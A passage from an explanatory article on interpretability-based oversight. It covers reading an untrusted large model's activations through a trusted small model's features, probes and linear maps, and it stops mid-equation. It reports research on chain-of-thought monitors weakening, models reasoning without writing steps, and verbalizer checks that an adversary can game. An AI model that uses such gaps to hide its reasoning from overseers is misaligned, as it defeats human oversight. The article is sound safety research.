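# Reading an Untrusted Model's Activations Through a Trusted Model's Concepts

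## What does it mean to read one model through another's concepts?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by looking at its internal numbers as well as its output. Most of its tools are specific to one model, so what a team learns from studying one network closely does not apply directly to the next. Reading one model through another's concepts is an attempt to reuse that work. An overseer, such as a developer's safety team or a government institute, has studied a small language model and wants to use that knowledge to find out what a larger model, which it cannot vouch for, is processing.

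The small model, A, is called *trusted* because the overseer is prepared to rely on its behaviour and on what researchers have learned about its internals. The overseer has no such assurance about the large model, B, so B is called *untrusted*, whether or not anything is actually wrong with it. Most large models of 2026 are untrusted in this sense. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that frontier systems will always behave as intended.

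### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define that total as the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of every block up to and including the layer in question:

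$$h^{\ell} = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding (the vector the token starts with), and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $k$. The running total is the *residual stream*. We use *activation* to mean its value at one layer for one token. An activation is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium.

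A single number from the list means little on its own. Researchers in the field generally work from the Linear Representation Hypothesis, the assumption that the things a model keeps track of, called *features*, correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, if the hypothesis holds for "text in French", there is some direction $v$ along which activations lie far out when the passage is French and close to zero when it is English. The dot product $h \cdot v$ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) measures how far along $v$ the activations $h$ lie. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, think it unlikely that every feature is a direction, and other researchers have found some that are not. Still, enough features seem to behave this way for tools built on the assumption to work.

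A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of ordinary text plausibly has to represent many more properties than that. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) summarises the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Two random directions of length one in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 (one over the square root of 768), so a strong "French" signal adds only about 4 percent of its strength to the reading of an unrelated feature. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. However, usually no single neuron corresponds to French, and nobody can identify the features just by looking at the neurons.

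The usual tool for recovering them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. In the notation of Chen and colleagues:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)W_d + b_d = \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_{d,i} + b_d$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. Each column of $W_e$ is a direction to detect, and $\sigma$ sets negative or weak responses to zero, so that $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. The right-hand formula is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction, a row of $W_d$, by the feature's strength and adding up the results. Training pushes the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and keeps the strengths sparse, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the $k$ largest. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared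 SAEs on three small models, with targets ranging from about 50 to 820 active features per token. SAEs have far more features in total, and some of those that Chen and colleagues trained have 32,768. For a French sentence about cheese, the "text in French" feature might be strong, "food" moderate and several dozen others weak.

Training yields numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher or, now often, a language model collects the passages that activate it most and writes down what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess from examples. A feature labelled "text in French" may respond to accented letters, or to Romance languages generally if the sample contained no Italian. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists other known problems, including duplicate features, single concepts split over several features, and feature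 sets that vary with the random seed used in training. A large set of labelled features is called a *concept dictionary*. Despite these flaws, it is the main thing an overseer has for A and lacks for B.

When the overseer cares about only one property, a *probe* is enough. This is a simple classifier, usually a single direction $w$, that gives an activation $h$ the score $h \cdot w$. To detect French, for example, the crudest way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activation on English passages from the average on French ones. Sadeghi and Becker call this the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$. A better detector is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary within each class. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions along which French passages differ widely among themselves, for instance by topic. The standard measure of a probe is its *AUROC*,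 the chance that a random French passage scores above a random English one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so the overseer must still decide what score should raise an alarm.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. One way to test whether the model uses it is to intervene with a *steering vector*, a direction added to the activations to change behaviour. Chen and colleagues made steering vectors for languages from EuroParl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. They took 100 paired examples in English and another language, subtracted the mean activation on the English tokens from the mean on the other language's tokens, and scaled the result to length one. While the model answered prompts that never mentioned a language, they set the activation's component along that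 direction to its usual value for the target language. If the model then answers in French, the direction affects the output language and is not merely correlated with French text.

A concept such as French may need one direction for detecting it in a model's activations and another for steering the model toward it. Sadeghi and Becker compared detecting and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting differed from the best direction for steering, which was closer to the plain mean difference. An SAE already allows for this, since a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Anyone who transfers a concept from one model to another has to decide which of the two directions to transfer.

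### Three ways of reading across models

None of these tools works from A to B without some way to connect the two models' activation spaces. B's activations are usually longer lists of numbers than A's. Even when the lengths match, the seventeenth number in A's list has no particular relation to the seventeenth in B's, because each model develops its own axes during training.

The most direct connection is translation. The overseer runs the same text through both models and fits a *stitch*, a simple learned map, that turns B's activation on a token into an estimate of A's activation on the same token. This *down-map* lets A's tools run on B's activations. The arithmetic makes it plain what kind of reading this is. If the down-map sends $h_B$ to $h_B P + b$, then A's French probe $w$ gives the score

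$$(h_B P + b)\,w = h_B\,(Pw) + bw$$

which is an ordinary probe on B with direction $Pw$, plus a constant. Nobody had to label any of B's activations to get it, and A does not even have to run at the moment of reading. A's contribution was to settle where to look.

Alternatively, the overseer can learn one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the *crosscoder*, an SAE trained on two models' activations together. Each feature has a single strength per token but a separate direction in each model. "Text in French" would then be one entry, and what researchers learned about it from studying A would also apply to B. However, the concepts are no longer purely A's, because B's activations helped shape the dictionary.

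Both of these methods produce a list of features with strengths. The overseer can instead train A as a *verbalizer*, which takes an activation as input and describes it in words, such as "French text, about to name a cheese". No one has to fix the list of concepts beforehand. *VERS* (2026) tried a version of this within the Qwen3 family, with only partial success. It used linear maps to feed the activations of larger models into a verbalizer trained for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

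Each method asks the overseer to rely on different parts:

| Way of reading | Reader | Map | Labels | Fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate B's activations into A's space | A's dictionary or probes | The down-map | Those written for A's features, or the examples behind A's probe | Text run through both models to fit the map |
| Learn one dictionary for both | The crosscoder | None separate; training does the matching | Those written for the shared features | Text run through both models to train the crosscoder |
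| Let A describe B's activations | A, after training as a verbalizer | Whatever carries B's activations into A | None; the output is free text | The verbalizer's training examples, and the text for any map |

A probe or a dictionary is fixed arithmetic that the overseer can inspect, but a verbalizer is a language model that will produce a fluent sentence whether or not the activation supports it. A common check is whether another network can rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found this check fragile, because a description can pass it without being faithful and an adversary can game it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, are typically small trained additions to the model they read. Most of the reader is then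 B itself, so an overseer who distrusts B has little reason to trust the reader. Using A as the reader avoids this problem but requires a map from B's activations to A's.

It is hard to tell from a map's overall fit how well a particular probe will transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a study of six models from four families, found that better alignment between two models' activations does not mean that probes transfer better between them. The fit is an average over a great deal of text, so a good fit does not guarantee that the French probe will work, and a rarer concept counts for even less in the average. The choice of text matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues fitted their stitches on general internet text and left chat-formatted data for later work, so their maps had no examples of the conversations in which people use these models. In an untrusted model, the states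 of most interest are likely to be unusual ones, for which such a map has the fewest examples.

Errors in the labels are the easiest to overlook, because even a perfect map preserves them. If A's "French" feature actually responds to accented letters, the overseer will misread B in the same way it misreads A.

### Why not study the larger model directly?

An overseer with access to B's activations could train a dictionary on B, and should if quality were the only concern. Chen and colleagues report that a dictionary carried over from A without further training is clearly worse than one trained fully on B. The case for borrowing A's dictionary is partly that training a new one takes a lot of time, computation and storage. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that training a set of 30 SAEs on two graphics processors took about 17 hours for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model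 with some two billion parameters, and about 60 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls the resources needed for training a major practical limitation of the method, and attributes much of the demand to producing the data, since each training example requires a run of the language model. Storing those examples can take several terabytes, according to *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), and *ScopeSAE* (2026) points out that using a separate SAE for every layer requires a training run for each one.

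Sixty hours on two processors would not stop a serious laboratory. Compute becomes a real reason to reuse A's concepts when models are much larger, when dictionaries are needed at many layers, and above all when the work must be repeated for each new release. Probes take little compute to train, but they also need retraining when the model changes, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* notes that this typically means gathering fresh labels. Someone must also examine the features and check their labels, which the overseer has already done for A.

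A common way to monitor an AI agent is to have another language model read its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties this method depends on are weakening, based on the institute's testing of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One of the report's measurements is how much a model can work out without writing any steps. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. The work behind such a solution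 happens in the activations, so a monitor that reads only text has no access to it.

OpenAI researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing and control what their written reasoning contains. They found that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at unwritten reasoning, and that later stages of training can increase models' control over their written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies.

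Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe reading a model's internals as a promising fallback that is still too immature to make up for losses in other forms of oversight. Their UK AISI report from May, *Loss of Oversight*, draws on interviews with 25 experts. Linear probes are starting to enter production use, while more advanced techniques remain experimental.

All this is a reason to read B's activations by some means. The narrower case for reading them through A is that the overseer already has A's dictionary, and that a reader built from A does not depend on B's good behaviour the way a reader built from B does. Both advantages matter only if B represents things in roughly the way A does, and the experts whom Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how far AI systems use concepts that humans do not have.

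## Do separately trained models represent the same things?

Researchers have been asking for more than a decade whether separately trained networks learn the same internal representations, and their answers seem to conflict. This is partly because "the same" can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for one meaning as if it supported another.

### Four meanings of "the same"

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What an overseer could do with it |
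|---|---|---|
| Shared information: probes can read the same properties from both models | Probes trained separately on each model score about equally well | Expect that a probe for B exists, without knowing where to look |
| Shared neighbours: both models place the same inputs close together | For most inputs, the list of closest inputs is much the same in both | Expect that inputs close to a known case in A are also close to it in B |
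| Linear match: a linear map turns B's activations, and the features in them, into A's | A stitch still works on text that played no part in fitting it | Run A's probes and dictionary on B's activations |
| Shared entries: dictionaries trained separately on the two models contain the same features | Most features in each dictionary have a close partner in the other | Copy labels from one dictionary to the other |

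These claims do not rank neatly from weakest to strongest. Suppose models A and B both represent only two things, the language of a passage and its topic. In A, language counts for 3 units and topic for 1, so a French passage about cheese sits at (3, 1), a French passage about law at (3, 0) and an English passage about cheese at (0, 1). The French cheese passage is 1 unit from the French law passage and 3 units from the English cheese passage. In B, language counts for 1 unit and topic for 3, so the same passages sit at (1, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the French cheese passage is now closest to the English one about cheese. Although the nearest neighbours differ, a stitch that multiplies B's first number by 3 and divides its second by 3 recovers A's activations exactly, and a probe can detect French in both models.

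Two models can therefore match linearly without sharing neighbours. A linear match does imply that they share information, at least the kind a linear probe can read, because the map turns any probe on A into a probe on B. If two models agreed on every distance between inputs, a rotation would turn one model's representation into the other's, which is the strictest kind of linear match. Agreement on neighbour lists is much weaker, because the lists stay the same under any bending of the space that keeps distances in the same order.

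Which dictionary entries two models share depends on how the dictionaries divide the activation space as well as on the space itself. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that dictionary methods, unlike methods that align whole representations, assume that the underlying shared representation is sparse. An overseer who wants to translate B's activations into A's space needs the two spaces to match linearly, but most of the published evidence is about whether models place the same inputs near each other.

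### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained the same image classifier four times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across the validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close match. Groups of units matched better than individual units did, and several networks shared small subspaces even though the individual units spanning them differed. Li and colleagues suggested that some units might match poorly because one network uses, for example, six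 units to cover human faces and another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner.

The best-known modern claim is more sweeping. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which images and text would be shadows of the same world. To test this they gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and measured how far the two sets of neighbours overlapped:

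$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ items closest to item $i$ in the first model, $N'_k(i)$ is the same for the second model, and $m$ is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image–caption pairs and 10 neighbours, for which unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They left open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

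Several groups re-tested the claim in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. This happens partly because wider models get higher chance scores on measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities among the inputs at once. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers, and counting only the excess over the shuffled scores. Across 204 vision–language pairs, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed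 near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

That conclusion may depend on the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that correcting a best-of-all-layers score can itself remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four model families they examined. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

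*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, the researchers joined all the inputs with the shortest network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that more capable models had more links in common. The agreement weakened when the links' lengths also had to match. Shi and colleagues replied that about 88 percent of the shared links connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats information already in the neighbour lists.

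Measured similarity also depends heavily on the size of the test set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a huge one, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption naming the same make, so the two lists overlap less. The overlap stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

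The same-modality results in these studies are the most useful for an overseer whose A and B both read text. Same-modality pairs, such as the OpenLLaMA language models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged pools. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models from different families ordered captions by similarity within a single image category, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, and found that the overlap hardly changed as the test set grew from the captions of 256 images to those of 16,384.

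This is fairly strong evidence that language models share neighbours on ordinary text, but much weaker evidence about the unusual states an overseer worries about. The pattern also may not extend indefinitely to more capable models. When Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, the rise in alignment with vision levelled off for recent models that do well on reasoning benchmarks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, high similarity may reflect spurious correlations. Analysing what each model uses the representation for would be a better test.

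### Matching features between language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features directly in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two language models, each with its own SAE, and paired every feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it best. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and the like, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs.

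Lan and colleagues paired the features by when they fire, then tested whether the two models' feature directions were arranged in the same way. Their main measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), scores how well linear changes of coordinates can line up the two sets of directions, with 1 being a perfect fit. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave less than 0.001. In the toy example with language and topic, too, a linear map fits well even though the distances differ.

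Some groups of related features matched better than others. Between two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs within the group. Country features scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, where the difference from shuffled pairs was not statistically significant.

The result supports a linear match for the features that passed the filters, which favoured matching pairs. A discarded feature may have had no counterpart, or one that the method missed. Pairing features also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so every comparison used models with the same tokenizer.

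### One model, many dictionaries

Features can go unmatched even when both dictionaries come from the same model, so differences between models can't be the only cause. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the same feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

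Paulo and Belrose compared them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Only 42 percent of the features met this standard. For larger dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single SAE. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

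Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters embedded inside longer words. An overseer who trained only the other dictionary might not have learned that the model has a direction for those citations.

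Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as dictionaries got larger or used more features per token, and rose with longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more stable than the type that keeps only the $k$ strongest. They also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, which probably explains some of another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

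Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature from one run had a close match in about 75 percent of the others. Their setting was easier, with half as many features and a looser definition of a match, so the figure does not contradict the earlier 42 percent. Most features had matches in either nearly every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

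Removing the stable features damaged both the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

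Taken together, the unstable features from one run still spanned much the same subspace as those from another, as Li and colleagues had found for groups of units in image classifiers. Suppose GPT-2 represents formal French, Canadian French and legal French along three perpendicular directions. One SAE might learn exactly those directions, while another learns mixtures of them that reconstruct the activations almost as well. An equal mixture of two of the original directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and just passes the 0.7 threshold. An equal mixture of all three has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each and fails, although it lies within the same subspace.

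So it is misleading to speak of "the" concept dictionary of a model. The overseer of A has one of many dictionaries that training could have produced, and the labels belong to that one. A may represent French legal citations even if this dictionary has no entry for them. Paulo and Belrose call the features "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

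Comparisons between models need the overlap between dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds as a baseline. If two such dictionaries of A share only 42 percent of their entries, a 40 percent overlap between a dictionary of A and a dictionary of B would not suggest that the models themselves differ.

Differences between dictionaries are a smaller problem for the translation approach. An overseer who maps B's activations into A's space uses the same dictionary throughout, and so needs a linear match rather than shared entries. Even a perfect linear match does not guarantee shared entries, since the two SAEs on Pythia-160M were given identical activations and their entries still differed.

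### Why training might push models together

Most large language models are trained on overlapping internet text, and nearly all start by learning to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why such training might lead to similar representations. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many unusual ways of fitting the same data.

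They back this up with a proof for an idealised learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred near each other. The best such learner arranges its vectors so that, up to a constant, their dot product equals the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

$$K(x_a,x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

If "fromage" appears near "baguette" a hundred times more often than it does overall, $K$ is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Two ideal learners that see the same co-occurrences learn the same dot products, and so the same neighbours. The proof assumes that every observation captures the underlying event completely, which is unrealistic for images and captions but less of a problem for two models that read the same text. A bigger problem is that language models learn to predict tokens, which is not the task in the proof.

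For models that predict tokens, there is a simple argument for a linear match, at least in the final layer. A language model gets its scores for the next token by multiplying its last activation by a matrix $U$ with one column per token. Suppose A and B gave identical scores on every input. Then

$$h_A U_A = h_B U_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_A = h_B\,U_B U_A^{+}$$

where $U_A^{+}$ is a matrix that undoes $U_A$. Such a matrix exists as long as the rows of $U_A$ are linearly independent, which is plausible with hundreds or thousands of rows and tens of thousands of tokens. Equal predictions would thus force an exact linear map from B's last activation to A's. They would not force equal distances. Shi and colleagues make this point for linear output layers in general: any invertible linear change to the activations leaves the outputs alone if the output matrix makes up for it.

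Details of training can determine aspects of a model's representations that the task does not. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders and found that none of 48 pairs agreed on distances or neighbours without a penalty on large weights, however much data they had. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures, however, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without the penalty, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

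A and B will not give identical scores. B is usually the better predictor, which is why people want to use it. The argument also covers only the last layer. Huh and colleagues expect a model with less information or capacity to align with a stronger one only up to a limit, so a small A may lack some of what B represents.

### Natural latents

Another theoretical argument does not involve neural networks. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model explains the observations with *latents*, which are variables the agent never observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses.

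The setting has two assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent's latent must also account for everything that links those parts, so that they are independent once the latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$$

Alice then gets her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that it can be worked out from either part of the world alone. Formally, $H(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda^A\mid X_2)=0$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one half reveals almost nothing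 more about the other.

The proof has two directions. If Alice's latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, it is information the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each accounts for the link between them. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be possible to work it out from each part alone.

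The result holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's has a redundancy error of $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Both batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Knowing the coin's bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

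Suppose A is Alice, B is Bob, and the two parts of the world are the two halves of a long document. Either half shows that the document is in French, so "French" is redundant. It is not a natural latent by itself, because the halves also share a topic and an author. However, the core theorem only requires Alice's concept to be redundant and Bob's to mediate. If B's internal state accounts for everything the two halves have in common, that state determines whether the document is in French, whatever concepts B uses. An overseer needs this direction, from B's state to A's concept, but the result does not guarantee that B's concepts exist in A.

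A real pair of models can break each of the conditions. The theorem assumes that the two agents' predictions match, but B usually predicts better than A, and the error bounds allow only for imperfect mediation and redundancy. Mediation is doubtful for the single-layer, single-token activation that an overseer reads. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens directly, so no single activation has to carry everything that connects the two halves. Redundancy fails for anything that shows up in only one place, such as a single false statement in a long, otherwise honest answer.

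Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that some function from B's latents to A's exists. That function could be far too complicated for a linear stitch, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still face the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also covers only concepts that explain observations both agents predict, which may exclude a plan B is forming about its next action.

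## How is a map between two models' activations fitted, and what does a good fit prove?

The theory does not settle whether a simple map connects any particular pair of models, so an overseer has to fit one by ordinary regression and see how well it works. Deciding what a good fit means is much harder than fitting the map, and researchers have disagreed about it for years.

### The basic procedure

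To fit a down-map, which estimates A's activations from B's, the overseer first runs both models on the same text. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each sample was 512 tokens long, or about 92 million tokens in total, except for the Gemma models, where they used 128-token samples to save computation. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used ten million tokens of the Pile, another general collection, and mixed in chatbot conversations for chat-tuned models.

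Each of B's activations then needs a partner from A. When the models share a tokenizer, the tenth token in one is the tenth token in the other. Both activations reflect exactly the same text, because these models read from left to right. With different tokenizers the positions may not match, since one model may treat "fromage" as a single token while the other splits it into "from" and "age". An overseer can then pair activations only where a token ends at the same character in both models. Sadeghi and Becker, whose three models come from different families, paired only the last token of each text. That gives one pair per text, so they used each Wikipedia sentence twice, once in full and once cut off halfway. Bello and colleagues kept to models with the same tokenizer and regard transfer between tokenizers as an open problem.

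The overseer also has to choose which layers to connect. Bello and colleagues matched layers at a similar relative depth, and Sadeghi and Becker used a layer about 44 percent of the way up in each model. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in A and chose the layer in B that correlated best with it under SVCCA, which paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium.

Similarity measures can pick out the wrong layers to match. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested whether such measures could match up the layers of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. In small vision transformers, a close relative of SVCCA found the right layer 8 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, and the best measure found it 35 percent of the time. Picking a neighbouring layer by mistake may do little harm if the two layers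 are much alike.

What remains is the regression. Let $H_B$ be a table with one row for each of B's activations and $H_A$ the table of A's activations in the same order, both with their column averages subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the matrix $P$ as follows:

$$P=\arg\min_{P}\;\|H_A-H_BP\|_F^2+\lambda\|P\|_F^2=(H_B^{\top}H_B+\lambda I)^{-1}H_B^{\top}H_A,\qquad b=\bar h_A-\bar h_B P$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is the map's total squared error, and the second penalises large coefficients, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The constant $b$ adds the averages back, which makes the map *affine* (linear plus a constant). Sadeghi and Becker had 12,800 texts to estimate several thousand coefficients for each number in the target activation. With so little data, a regression without a penalty would partly fit noise. They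 chose $\lambda$ by trying values on another 3,200 texts.

The usual score for the result is $R^2$, measured on text that played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\|h_A-\hat h_A\|^2}{\sum\|h_A-\bar h_A\|^2}$$

A map that always outputs A's average activation scores 0, and a perfect map scores 1. Sadeghi and Becker's maps scored between 0.48 and 0.70 on held-out neutral sentences, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the paper's truthfulness and sentiment texts. Some of this drop may come from the measure itself, which compares the map's errors with the spread of the activations, and that spread is probably smaller for texts of a single kind. Even so, a good score on general text is a poor guide to how well the map works on the texts an overseer cares about.

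### Fitting both directions together

An overseer who also wants an up-map could run the same regression with the models exchanged, as Sadeghi and Becker did, but the two maps would not undo each other. Suppose models A and B each had only one number, scaled to the same spread, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.8. The best estimate of A's number would be 0.8 times B's, and the best estimate of B's would be 0.8 times A's, so a round trip would multiply the original number by 0.64.

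Chen and colleagues need maps that come close to undoing each other, because carrying an SAE from A to B uses both of them. They therefore train the up-map $T_\uparrow(h_A)=h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow$ and the down-map $T_\downarrow(h_B)=h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$ together, by gradient descent, to minimise

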